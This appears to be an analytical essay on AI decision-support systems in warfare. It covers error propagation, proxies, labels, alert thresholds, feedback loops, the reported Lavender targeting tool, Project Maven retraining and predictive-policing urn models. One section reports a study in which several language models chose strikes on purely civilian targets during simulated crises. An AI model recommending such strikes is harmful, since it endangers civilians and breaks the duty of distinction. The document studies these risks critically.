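Assaad and Williams imagine an AI-based DSS that advises leaders directly on whether to go to war. They draw on the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza. Their system has three sets of models:

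- Warning models, which learn from examples that people have labelled, search sensor data for departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches or heavier traffic on strategic routes.
- Outlier models, which learn without labels, search intelligence, media reports and transcripts of communications for anything unusual.
- Planning models take the threat analysis that results, add data on geography, military resources and the adversary's movements, and suggest strategies for using force.

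The leader also has human advisers and can ignore the system. But the threat analysis goes both to the leader and to the planning models, so an error in it reaches the leader twice, once as a warning and once as an assumption behind the plan.

Suppose the warning models were trained to recognise normal traffic from two years of peacetime images, and the adversary's main motorway never closed in that time. A flood now closes it, and civilian lorries crowd onto a road past a military depot. The warning models flag heavier traffic on a strategic route. Newspapers report the queues, and the outlier models flag the reports, so the threat analysis now contains two warnings caused by the same flood.

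Suppose also that the chance of an imminent attack was 1 per cent before any warning, and that each warning is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. One warning raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and two independent warnings would raise it to about 50 per cent. The software reports 50 per cent because its developers gave it no way to detect that both warnings came from the same lorries.

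The planning models start from this figure. In Assaad and Williams's design, the model of the adversary's movements learned from civilian data, presumably collected in peacetime, so it predicts that the adversary's troops will be in their barracks, as on any other weekday. But the adversary has noticed extra reconnaissance flights over the road and dispersed its troops. The system recommends an early strike on the barracks and estimates a good chance of success. The leader then reads two false statements, each of which makes the other more persuasive: that an attack is as likely as not, and that a strike now would probably prevent it.

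### Tracing the error and testing the system

An inquiry into this strike would struggle to find a faulty part. The warning models correctly detected more lorries, the outlier models correctly picked out unusual news, and the people who labelled the images may have made no mistakes. The warning would be weaker if investigators reran the system without the newspaper reports, or if developers retrained the models on images from a flood, so the inquiry could reasonably name either the reports or the training images as the cause. Other systems may also use the same sensors for different purposes, which would give investigators more connections to check.

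An army could still trace the error in some cases. Assaad and Williams point to chain-of-responsibility models, which are used to examine a system from design to deployment and find where it failed. An army that had stored every input and every version of its models could replay the day of the flood, changing one input at a time. But it would do this only once somebody suspected an error, which might be after the strike.

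Before use, developers can check whether the warning models detect a missile launch, but a realistic test of the whole system needs an adversary who believes that war may be near. Assaad and Williams conclude that such a test may be impossible until leaders have acted and seen the consequences.

Past crises can be replayed as a substitute, but there have been few of them. If the system gave sound advice in all 20 of 20 replayed crises, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to below 1 per cent would require 299 crises without a failure, and the limit would apply to the next crisis only if it resembled them. Müller and colleagues warn that historical data may not suit a new context.

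Wargames can include an opponent who reacts. Assaad and Williams cite a RAND Corporation wargaming study, Wong and colleagues' *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. The study is evidence that the risk of escalation can come from interaction between people and machines. It cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis, when decision-makers would have much more to lose.

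### Large effects, persistence and irreversibility

Paz lists path dependence and irreversibility among the core properties of complex adaptive systems, along with nonlinearity and emergence. This conflates the claims that a small error can have a large effect, that an error can persist, and that an error can become irreversible. Complexity alone supports only the first claim.

Suppose an army calls up its reserves whenever its detection software counts 30 launchers near the border. One false detection that raises the count from 29 to 30 sends thousands of people to their units. The effect is large, but if the software makes a fresh count each morning, the error does not carry over to the next day.

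Whether an error persists depends on how much of it carries over from one day to the next. Suppose an estimate of the number of launchers starts ten too high. If half the error carries over each day, it falls below one launcher after four days. If all of it carries over, the estimate stays ten too high indefinitely. If the error grows by 10 per cent a day, perhaps because analysts search hardest where the map already shows launchers, it more than doubles in eight days. The system's complexity alone does not determine which of these patterns occurs.

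A persistent error may be easy to undo. A wrong symbol can stay on a map for ten years and take a minute to remove. But an error that lasts an hour can lead to a strike that kills people, which correcting the map cannot reverse. Lock-in differs from both because an army can leave the path if it is willing to pay enough. Paz argues that some trajectories become difficult or impossible to reverse because of market dominance, infrastructural lock-in and institutional routines. Theories of increasing returns and institutions already explain these causes, so complexity theory adds little on this point.

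Small errors in a complex system can have large effects, but the 1983 false alarm shows that they do not always. A Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the alarm was false and stopped an error that could have had enormous effects.

### Whether the theory predicts anything measurable

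Paz complains that people often use "complexity" as a rhetorical label for difficulty, scale or uncertainty. Military writers adopted the vocabulary of complexity well before the current generation of AI. NSI's *Complex Adaptive Systems* (2020), an interview with the communication scholar Sean Lawson, describes his book on how chaos theory, complexity theory and network science entered US military thought. The popularity of these terms is not evidence that they explain current AI.

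In its general form, the theory rules out very little. Almost any result would fit one of two statements Paz makes, that small regulatory changes can have disproportionate effects and that large interventions can have surprisingly little impact.

Researchers can test the theory on a particular system. Suppose a warning system has three stages, each right 95 per cent of the time, and its advice is right only when all three are. If the errors are independent, the advice should be right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A result near this figure in an exercise would suggest that the system is merely complicated and that testing its parts is enough. A result of 60 per cent under the same conditions would show that combining the stages creates errors that the separate tests missed. Testers could also compare the system's results against a scripted opponent with its results against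 one who is free to adapt.

Müller and colleagues quote a related claim from research on sociotechnical systems that improving only the technology, or only the human side, tends to create more unplanned interactions, including harmful ones. An army could test this by giving some units new software without extra training while others keep the old software. More unexpected failures in the upgraded units would support the claim. Assaad and Williams provide no such measurement because their system is hypothetical. Paz recommends simulation to reveal unintended consequences rather than to make predictions.

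### Lindsay's institutional argument

The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI works well in business because of the institutions around it. Companies can collect plenty of data, repeat similar tasks many times and rely on the law. In war, which is rare and unpredictable, information is unreliable and no higher authority enforces the rules, so commercial success may be a poor guide to performance in combat. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly in more institutionalised settings, and to adopt more formal procedures so that automation can work.

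Researchers could compare how well the same launcher tool performs on a border that an army has watched for ten years and in the first month of a war. Lindsay's argument implies that the tool will do worse in the war, where conditions are less stable, while complexity theory is consistent with either result.

Two developments count against a strong version of Lindsay's view. He suggests that the military AI revolution is always receding, but this is harder to maintain now that armed forces use AI to identify targets in war. Their use of these tools does not prove that the tools work well. Assaad and Williams also note that fine-tuning a large general-purpose model takes relatively little extra data. This weakens the argument from scarce data but does not refute it, because no model can learn how an enemy behaves in wartime from records that do not yet exist.

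Lindsay also distinguishes substitutes, which replace something, from complements, which make the replacement useful. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage, but it needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. His main military example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's research programme for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The speed of an attack seemed to make automation necessary, but the complements that automation needed proved frustrating. The programme never produced an operational system, so it shows how hard such a defence is to build, not how one would perform in war.

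The launcher tool saves analysts hours of searching by eye, but it too has complements, since the army needs people to label images, maintain data links and settle disputes about what counts as a launcher. Lindsay warns that this kind of administrative complexity can become unmanageable. The complexity can also make an error persist, which complexity theory alone does not explain. If the army sets up a labelling office with a fixed manual, a wrong definition in the manual will enter every new dataset, and the staff who have learned it will have reason to keep it. The same office could keep the records that an inquiry would need to find the mistake.

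## How early choices of data, labels and thresholds persist

Before a decision-support system reaches an analyst, someone must decide what it will predict, which measurable proxy will stand in for it, who will label the training examples, how much error is acceptable and what score will trigger an alert. These choices are easy to change in a prototype but harder to change once people have built other software, staffing plans and habits around them. Retraining the model can leave all of these choices unchanged.

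### What the system predicts

A commander wants to know whether a vehicle is a working missile launcher. No satellite image shows this directly, so the developers of the launcher tool need a proxy, a measurable sign to use instead. Suppose they choose a long vehicle with four or more axles and a raised frame. The proxy fails when the enemy builds wooden decoys or disguises its launchers as lorries. With ten times as many images, the model would recognise long vehicles with raised frames more reliably, but it would still flag the decoys.

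Other programs then depend on the proxy. A mapping program turns each flag into a launcher symbol, and a planning program counts the symbols to estimate how many missiles the enemy could fire at once. The planners see no sign that "launcher" means "long vehicle with a frame". If a developer corrected the definition, the planners' estimates would fall even if the enemy's forces had not changed.

Proxies for people can be even less reliable. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza. One, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when a person the military has marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm any other technical details. It objects that a phone is a poor proxy for a person because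 people in a war zone often change numbers and devices. More precise location data would not solve this problem, because it would still not show who is carrying the phone.

Data can also outlast the purpose it was collected for. Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of an Israeli military website about evacuations. The figures matched a ten-year-old census. The data resembled press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuation and planning operations, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm their origin or use. If commanders used these figures to judge how many civilians were in a block, the old count affected their estimates.

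### Labels and the tests that depend on them

Suppose that, under the labelling manual for the launcher tool, staff mark fuel tankers as launchers when the two travel together, because the first users wanted to find whole missile units. The test set contains 1,000 vehicles labelled "launcher", of which 200 are tankers. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly scores 100 per cent, although a fifth of its detections are tankers. A better model that detects only the 800 real launchers scores 80 per cent, because the test counts the tankers as missed launchers.

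If the training and test labels contain the same mistake, an army that chooses models by their test scores would reject a better model that avoids it. Retraining on the same labels cannot fix this. Somebody would have to relabel both sets, and the army could then no longer compare new scores with old ones. Developers can also distort the data before labelling begins. *We Need to Reduce Killer Military AI Bias Immediately* (2024), an opinion article in Fair Observer, points to the stage at which they discard data they consider irrelevant. A later team can restore that data only if somebody kept it.

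Armies often have just a few confirmed examples to train a model on, and positive-unlabelled learning is a method for this situation. Developers give the algorithm a set of confirmed launchers and a much larger set of vehicles that nobody has checked, and the algorithm finds features that distinguish the confirmed ones. The model then estimates the chance that a vehicle belongs to the confirmed set. To estimate the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, developers can divide that figure by the share of all launchers that analysts have confirmed.

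If a vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the confirmed set, and analysts have confirmed a fifth of all launchers, the chance that it is a launcher is 50 per cent (0.1 / 0.2). If they have confirmed two-fifths, the chance is only 25 per cent. Developers rarely know this share and have to estimate it, and their estimate affects every score.

The conversion also assumes that the confirmed launchers are representative of all launchers. If analysts have confirmed only launchers parked in the open, the model will be poor at finding launchers in woods, and adding more examples of launchers in the open will not help.

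### Accepted error and the alert threshold

Suppose the army uses the launcher tool in two theatres of war with 100,000 vehicles each. At the current threshold, the tool finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. Launchers make up 1 per cent of vehicles in the original theatre and 0.1 per cent in the new one.

| | Original theatre | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,000 | 100 |
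| Launchers flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 8% |

The tool's error rates are the same in both theatres, but launchers are ten times rarer in the new one, so false alarms far outnumber correct alerts. If developers retrained the model and halved its false alarms, only 15 per cent of its alerts would be correct. They would have to cut false alarms by a factor of ten to get back to 48 per cent while still finding 90 per cent of launchers.

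The army could instead raise the threshold and accept that the tool will miss more launchers. Lowering it would find more launchers but produce more false alerts. If a lower threshold in the original theatre let the tool find 95 per cent of launchers but wrongly flag 3 per cent of other vehicles, only 24 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

A threshold is a single number and technically easy to change, but other parts of the organisation depend on it. The army has hired enough analysts for about 1,900 alerts a day. A planning rule requires a patrol when three alerts appear in one valley. The report template calls any vehicle above the threshold a "probable launcher", which in the new theatre is wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Commanders who learned in the original theatre that about half of alerts are right may not realise that far fewer are right in the new one.

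Retraining can also change what a score means. A new model might give 0.8 to vehicles that the old one scored at 0.6. If integrators keep the threshold at 0.8 because that number appears in the manuals and training courses, they will change the error rate without deciding to.

The calculation favours the tool because it assumes that the model works equally well in both theatres. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston may not work in Germany or Russia. Operators cannot always see that performance has dropped. The paper recommends making every deployment reversible, so that commanders can adjust or end it as conditions change.

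### What is known about Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli military's tool for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, is the best-known case of such choices being described in a system used in war. The most detailed account is an investigation by two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in AI targeting. The officers said Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

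One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians whose communications looked similar. Human Rights Watch cites a 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described the use of positive-unlabelled learning to find suspects. It believes the officer was describing Lavender or a tool that relies on the same technology.

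A senior officer told +972 and Local Call that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the known militants in Lavender's training data may have been unrepresentative of the junior operatives the army later used the system to find. This is an inference from how the method works, not the officer's claim.

The threshold reportedly varied. The same officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked peaked at 37,000. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

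The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Its spokesperson told +972 and Local Call that the tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The IDF (2024) also said in a June statement that media reports about its tools relied on unidentified sources.

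Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. A Washington Post report in the NZ Herald draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The Jerusalem Post, which appears to summarise the same report, describes a debate among senior officers about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. Such a debate would suggest that some people in the military doubted the tools, but it does not confirm the details about Lavender.

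If the 90 per cent figure is accurate and the error rate held at the peak, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked had no affiliation with Hamas. But the rate came from a sample from a particular period, and a lower threshold would normally add people with weaker evidence against them. The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. If they used the loose definition that the source described, they would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

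The reports do not establish lock-in. According to the officers, the army changed the threshold from day to day and cut back human checks within weeks, so those choices were easy to change. The training data are a more likely source of persistent error. If data on civil defence workers helped to shape the scores, a higher threshold would mark fewer people like them but would not remove the reason for their high ratings. RUSI's commentary found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. To show lock-in, an investigator would need to know whether the military recognised the problem, whether it removed those workers' data from later versions and, if not, what prevented it.

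### How language models pass on their tendencies

When an army buys a tool built on a large language model, the company that trained the model has already made many of the early choices. It trained a general-purpose base model on a vast amount of text, then adjusted it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Suppliers turn the model into a military product by fine-tuning it, connecting it to military data and writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. For example, Scale AI, an American company, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3 to make Defense LLaMA, which generates courses of action.

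If a base model tends to recommend force in ambiguous crises, every product built on it starts with that tendency. Two headquarters might buy planning assistants from different suppliers without knowing that both run on the same base model.

Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in a model's behaviour and use. They include the choice of training text, the constraints a company adds after training and the rules for which instructions take priority. The argument concerns AI in general, and Jedlička does not test it. One of Jedlička's examples is that some Chinese models reportedly refuse politically sensitive requests, in line with Chinese rules. This is evidence that a government's rules can affect a model's behaviour, but not that the effect would survive retraining by a foreign army.

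*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three base models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model ran 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five civilian and five dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces.

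Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a harm score, the expected number of civilian casualties, based on three past attacks. The scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
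| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models chose some strikes on purely civilian targets, which appear to violate the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four per simulation, in which the six countries could take up to 252 actions. But an army could not accept even an occasional recommendation to bomb a refugee camp.

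Every model's average harm score rose during the crises, which suggests that testing only the opening turns would understate the risk. Part of the rise may come from the design, since each model responded to five copies of itself rather than to human opponents.

Evidence of regional bias was weak. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and both it and LLaMA-3.1 chose about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With ten simulations per model and region, the experiment could have missed smaller effects. It also kept the countries anonymous, so it could not show whether naming them would change a model's choices.

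Drinkall acknowledges that half the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human baseline. Officers given the same list might also have chosen some dual-use targets. The results are therefore more useful for comparing these three models than for predicting what would happen in a real war, and newer models may behave differently.

Other researchers have used single questions instead of long simulations. Drinkall describes a 2025 test by Mavi and colleagues that gives models unlawful targeting orders and records whether they refuse. He also describes a Scale AI test that uses 400 expert-written crisis scenarios to measure models' preferences on matters such as escalation. A model could refuse every unlawful order and still do badly in Drinkall's simulations, where the models chose civilian strikes from a list without being ordered to.

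Drinkall considers it plausible that the risks would persist in models retrained for military use, because entrenched associations are hard to remove, but did not test this. A direct test would compare a base model's responses to the same crises before and after military fine-tuning.

### What replacing the base model can fix

Drinkall gave all three models the same scenarios, prompts and list of actions, so the results give some idea of what changing the model could achieve. Gemini-2.5 chose about three-quarters fewer civilian strikes than LLaMA-3.1, a statistically significant difference. The numbers of dual-use strikes did not differ significantly. The frequent dual-use strikes could come from a tendency all three models share or from the list of actions. If the list was the cause, replacing the model would not reduce them.

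An army that replaces the base model in a planning assistant would face the same uncertainty, because flaws can also come from the parts around the model:

| Source of the flaw | Hypothetical example | After the base model is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It tends to recommend force in ambiguous crises | The flaw goes if the new model lacks the tendency |
| Fine-tuning data | Old example plans treat every port as a military target | The flaw returns if the supplier reuses the plans |
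| System prompt | An instruction requires a strike option in every plan | The flaw remains if the new model follows the instruction |
| Labels in a connected tool | The launcher tool counts tankers as launchers | The new model receives the same false count |
| Alert threshold | The setting comes from a theatre with more launchers | Most alerts are still false |
| Review procedure | Analysts have 20 seconds to check each alert | Analysts still miss errors |

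Reusing the old assistant's answers as training examples could also pass its flaws on to the new model.

To find the source of a flaw, an army can change one part of the system at a time. Suppose the assistant recommends a strike in 30 of 100 test scenarios in which experts see no threat. Replacing the base model but keeping the old system prompt lowers the number to 28, while revising the prompt but keeping the old model lowers it to 9. Most of the problem is therefore in the prompt, and buying a new model would have helped little. The comparison works only if the army has kept the old model and prompt, and if the experts judged the scenarios without relying on the old system's labels.

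## How recommendations shape the data that later versions learn from

Labels and thresholds can introduce errors into a decision-support system before anyone uses it, and the system's own recommendations can add more once it is in use. Suppose the army uses the launcher tool to help plan reconnaissance. The tool predicts more launchers in a northern district than in a southern one, so the army sends more drones north. The drones find launchers there, analysts confirm them, and developers add the images to the training data. The next version then has more apparent evidence for favouring the north.

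This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or conditions that shape its later outputs. Every launcher in the new data may be real, but comparing the two districts is a mistake because nobody counted the launchers where the drones did not fly.

### Selective labels and performative prediction

Statisticians speak of selective labels when people learn the outcome only for the cases they acted on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court may want to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial, but it can't find out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail. Similarly, the army learns whether a vehicle was a launcher only if the tool flagged it and somebody checked.

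A common remedy for unrepresentative data is to give more weight to the recorded cases that most resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail with selective labels, even if the data include every relevant fact. For example, if the tool has never flagged a launcher under netting, the data may contain no such case to weight more heavily. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps. This would help an army less if its experts had all learned from the same tool.

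The problem is even harder when the decision-maker knew something that the data do not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this point about judges. Similarly, an analyst may dismiss a flag because a colleague called to explain it, but developers later see only the dismissal.

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call performative in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank charges a loan applicant more interest because it expects a default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves wrong, as when an app recommends a route as the fastest and drivers crowd onto it. Selective labels limit which launchers the army sees, though the launchers themselves may stay where they are. If the enemy moves them because of the extra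 flights, the prediction has also changed where the launchers are.

### Two districts with equal numbers of launchers

In a hypothetical example, an army has 100 drone flight hours a week to search two districts, north and south, that each contain 100 launchers. In either district, the drones find an average of one launcher every two hours. Because of an early error, 60 of the hours go to the north, so the drones find 30 launchers there and 20 in the south.

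If planners divide the next week's hours in proportion to these detections, the north gets 60 per cent again, and the expected split never changes. The data would seem to confirm any split, because each area's share of the detections matches its share of the hours. Here 60 per cent of the launchers found were in the north, but if the error had sent 80 hours there, 80 per cent would have been.

The error grows if planners favour the leading district more strongly. For example, if they divided the hours in proportion to the square of each district's detections, the north's share of flights would rise to 900 / (900 + 400), or 69 per cent, after one round.

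| North's share of flights | In proportion to detections | In proportion to squared detections | In proportion to detections per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one round | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| After three rounds | 60% | 96% | 50% |

An army is unlikely to write a rule that squares detections, but ranking places and concentrating on the top of the list can favour the leading places even more strongly. The policing simulation in *FairSense* (2025) sends extra officers to the 50 map cells with the highest predicted crime, so the cell in 51st place gets no extra officers. With only two districts, a rule that sent every flight to the top-ranked one would raise the north's share of flights from 60 to 100 per cent in one round.

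Counting detections per flight hour removes the error, because 30 launchers in 60 hours and 20 in 40 hours are the same rate. To do this, the army must log every hour flown, including hours with no detections. It also needs to make the correction early, because once the north has 96 per cent of the flights, the south gets only about four hours a week. Those hours would produce two detections on average but, by chance, none in roughly one week in seven. If planners then conclude that the south is empty and stop flying there, they will get no data that could show otherwise.

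The loop also slows naturally, because drones that keep returning to the north will start to find the same launchers again. If analysts count each launcher once and the drones eventually find nearly all of them in both districts, both counts approach 100 and the split becomes even again. The loop is therefore most dangerous where an army can watch only a small part of the territory.

### The urn model of predictive policing

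The formal result behind this example comes from research on police software. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, using drug-crime data from Oakland, California. In the simulation, the program repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn model, the kind of model Paul David compared to the spread of the QWERTY keyboard.

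In one model of predictive policing, an urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to the area it represents and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With six red balls and four black ones, the share averages 60 per cent, but 95 per cent of runs settle between about 30 and 86 per cent. With 600 and 400, the range narrows to between 57 and 63 per cent. A longer initial record therefore reduces the effect of chance on the forecast, but does not correct any error the record already contains.

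If the crime rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10 and 11 per cent, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. This resembles Arthur's model, except that the lead is in recorded crimes rather than users.

No war would last long enough for a very small difference between two areas to matter. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, the average path reaches a 60:40 split only after about 14,000 discoveries, which would take some 135,000 patrols. The split grows faster when the difference is larger or the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, removing each ball with a probability of 1 per cent a day. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

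Residents also report crimes, and their calls do not depend on where officers patrol. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is much closer to the correct figure. The police can remove the remaining error by discarding more of the crimes they discover in areas they patrol more. If area A gets 90 per cent of patrols and area B gets 10 per cent, they discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. In 300 simulations of PredPol, each covering a year, this filter kept patrols near the correct proportions, though the results remained noisy.

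The fix assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. They also assume that patrols should be proportional to crime. An army that only wants to find as many launchers as possible may be right to send every drone to the district with more of them, but it will not notice if the launchers move to the other district.

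*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a later study using real crime data, found a less regular pattern. In its Baltimore simulations, bias usually grew over time, but it could subside when the distribution of crime changed and then intensify again. A front line that moves every month might interrupt a military system's feedback loop in the same way, but on a quiet border the loop would have years to develop.

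### When retraining corrects the error

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model on that data returns the same model. The 60:40 forecast in the two-district example is stable because it matches the detections it leads to. It is also wrong, so an army can't assume a model is accurate just because retraining no longer changes it.

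Repeated retraining provably settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist when predictions strongly affect the data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that part of each outcome does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In his basic case, each round of retraining gives:

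new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Here s is the stable signal, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty that developers choose to pull predictions towards zero. Suppose two districts both have a stable signal of 10, with starting predictions of 30 and 20 and a feedback strength of 1.2. With no penalty, the predictions rise to 46 and 34, then to about 65 and 51, and keep growing. With a penalty of 1, they fall to 23 and 17, then to about 19 and 15, and both approach 12.5, which is still too high but is correctly the same for both districts.

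This result would not help the army in the two-district example, because raw detections contain no stable signal. A district with no flights has no detections, however many launchers it holds. Reports from ground troops could provide a stable signal, as long as the tool does not decide where the troops go. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case continues to appear in the data, which stops being true once the army stops flying over the south.

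Hardt shows that developers can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive versions of a model. In the example with the penalty, the first prediction falls by 7 and then by 4.2. The ratio of these drops, 0.6, multiplied by 1 + δ, gives the feedback strength of 1.2. The calculation works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant between versions, which is unlikely in a war.

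### Enemies who move, and strikes that destroy evidence

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers people who change their behaviour to influence a prediction, but it assumes that a given model produces the same kind of data whenever it is used. That assumption fails when an enemy is still learning how the tool works.

Evasion may even correct the army's error. If the enemy responds to the extra flights by moving 20 of the northern launchers south, the north has 80 launchers and 60 flight hours, while the south has 120 launchers and 40 hours. Expected detections are then the same in both areas, so planners who assign flights by expected detections go back to splitting the hours equally.

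Decoys have the opposite effect. If the enemy leaves its launchers in place and adds 50 convincing decoys in the north, the tool reports 45 launchers there and 20 in the south. The north's share of flights rises to 69 per cent under the proportional rule. Counting per flight hour no longer removes the error, because the north now has a higher rate of false detections. Planners who used that method would still send 60 per cent of flights north.

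Strikes can also change the outcome that the tool predicted. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes such intervention effects from selective labels. If the tool predicts that ten launchers will fire tonight and the army bombs all ten sites, the army can't tell from a quiet night whether the prediction was correct, because it can't observe what would have happened without the strikes.

After an attack, armed forces estimate what they hit and how badly they damaged it, in a process called battle damage assessment. Developers might want to use these assessments as training labels, but the assessments may not be independent of the tool's original recommendation. For example, an army might strike 100 vehicles that the tool identified as launchers, of which 80 were launchers and 20 were lorries. Assessors recognise five of the lorries from images of the wreckage. If they keep the original label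 for every vehicle they cannot identify, the army will record 95 successful strikes on launchers. The next version of the tool will then learn from images of 15 lorries labelled "launcher", taken either before or after the strikes.

The example is hypothetical, and some strikes produce much better evidence. For instance, a launcher's fuel may explode, or troops may reach the site. But this evidence is also selective, because troops inspect only the places they can reach.

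### What is known about retraining in military systems

Public sources describe retraining on analysts' corrections more clearly than retraining on the results of strikes. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, first deployed its software in Africa. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the terrain there differed from that in the training videos. According to C4ISRNET, if the software labelled a palm tree as a person, an analyst could press a button marked "train AI" to save the surrounding video frames. Staff then relabelled the frames and developers retrained the model, sometimes within about a day. In Africa Command, they did this six times in five days.

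Such a button can fix visible mistakes quickly. But an analyst is less likely to notice a person the software missed, and the button cannot supply video of places where no drone flew. Quick corrections also do not guarantee better strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI to its targeting, and found no evidence that AI reduced harm. The timing alone cannot show that Maven caused the rise or that retraining contributed to it.

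The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among its aims turning analysts' recorded observations into training labels and using AI to suggest options to the managers who direct satellites. If the two were connected, AI suggestions could influence which images later models learn from, but the agency does not claim to have connected them. Its director also said in 2025 that NGA was starting to train commercial models on the agency's own reports, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). If AI systems help to write those reports, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a proof that this kind of retraining stabilizes if the share of generated material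 is small enough.

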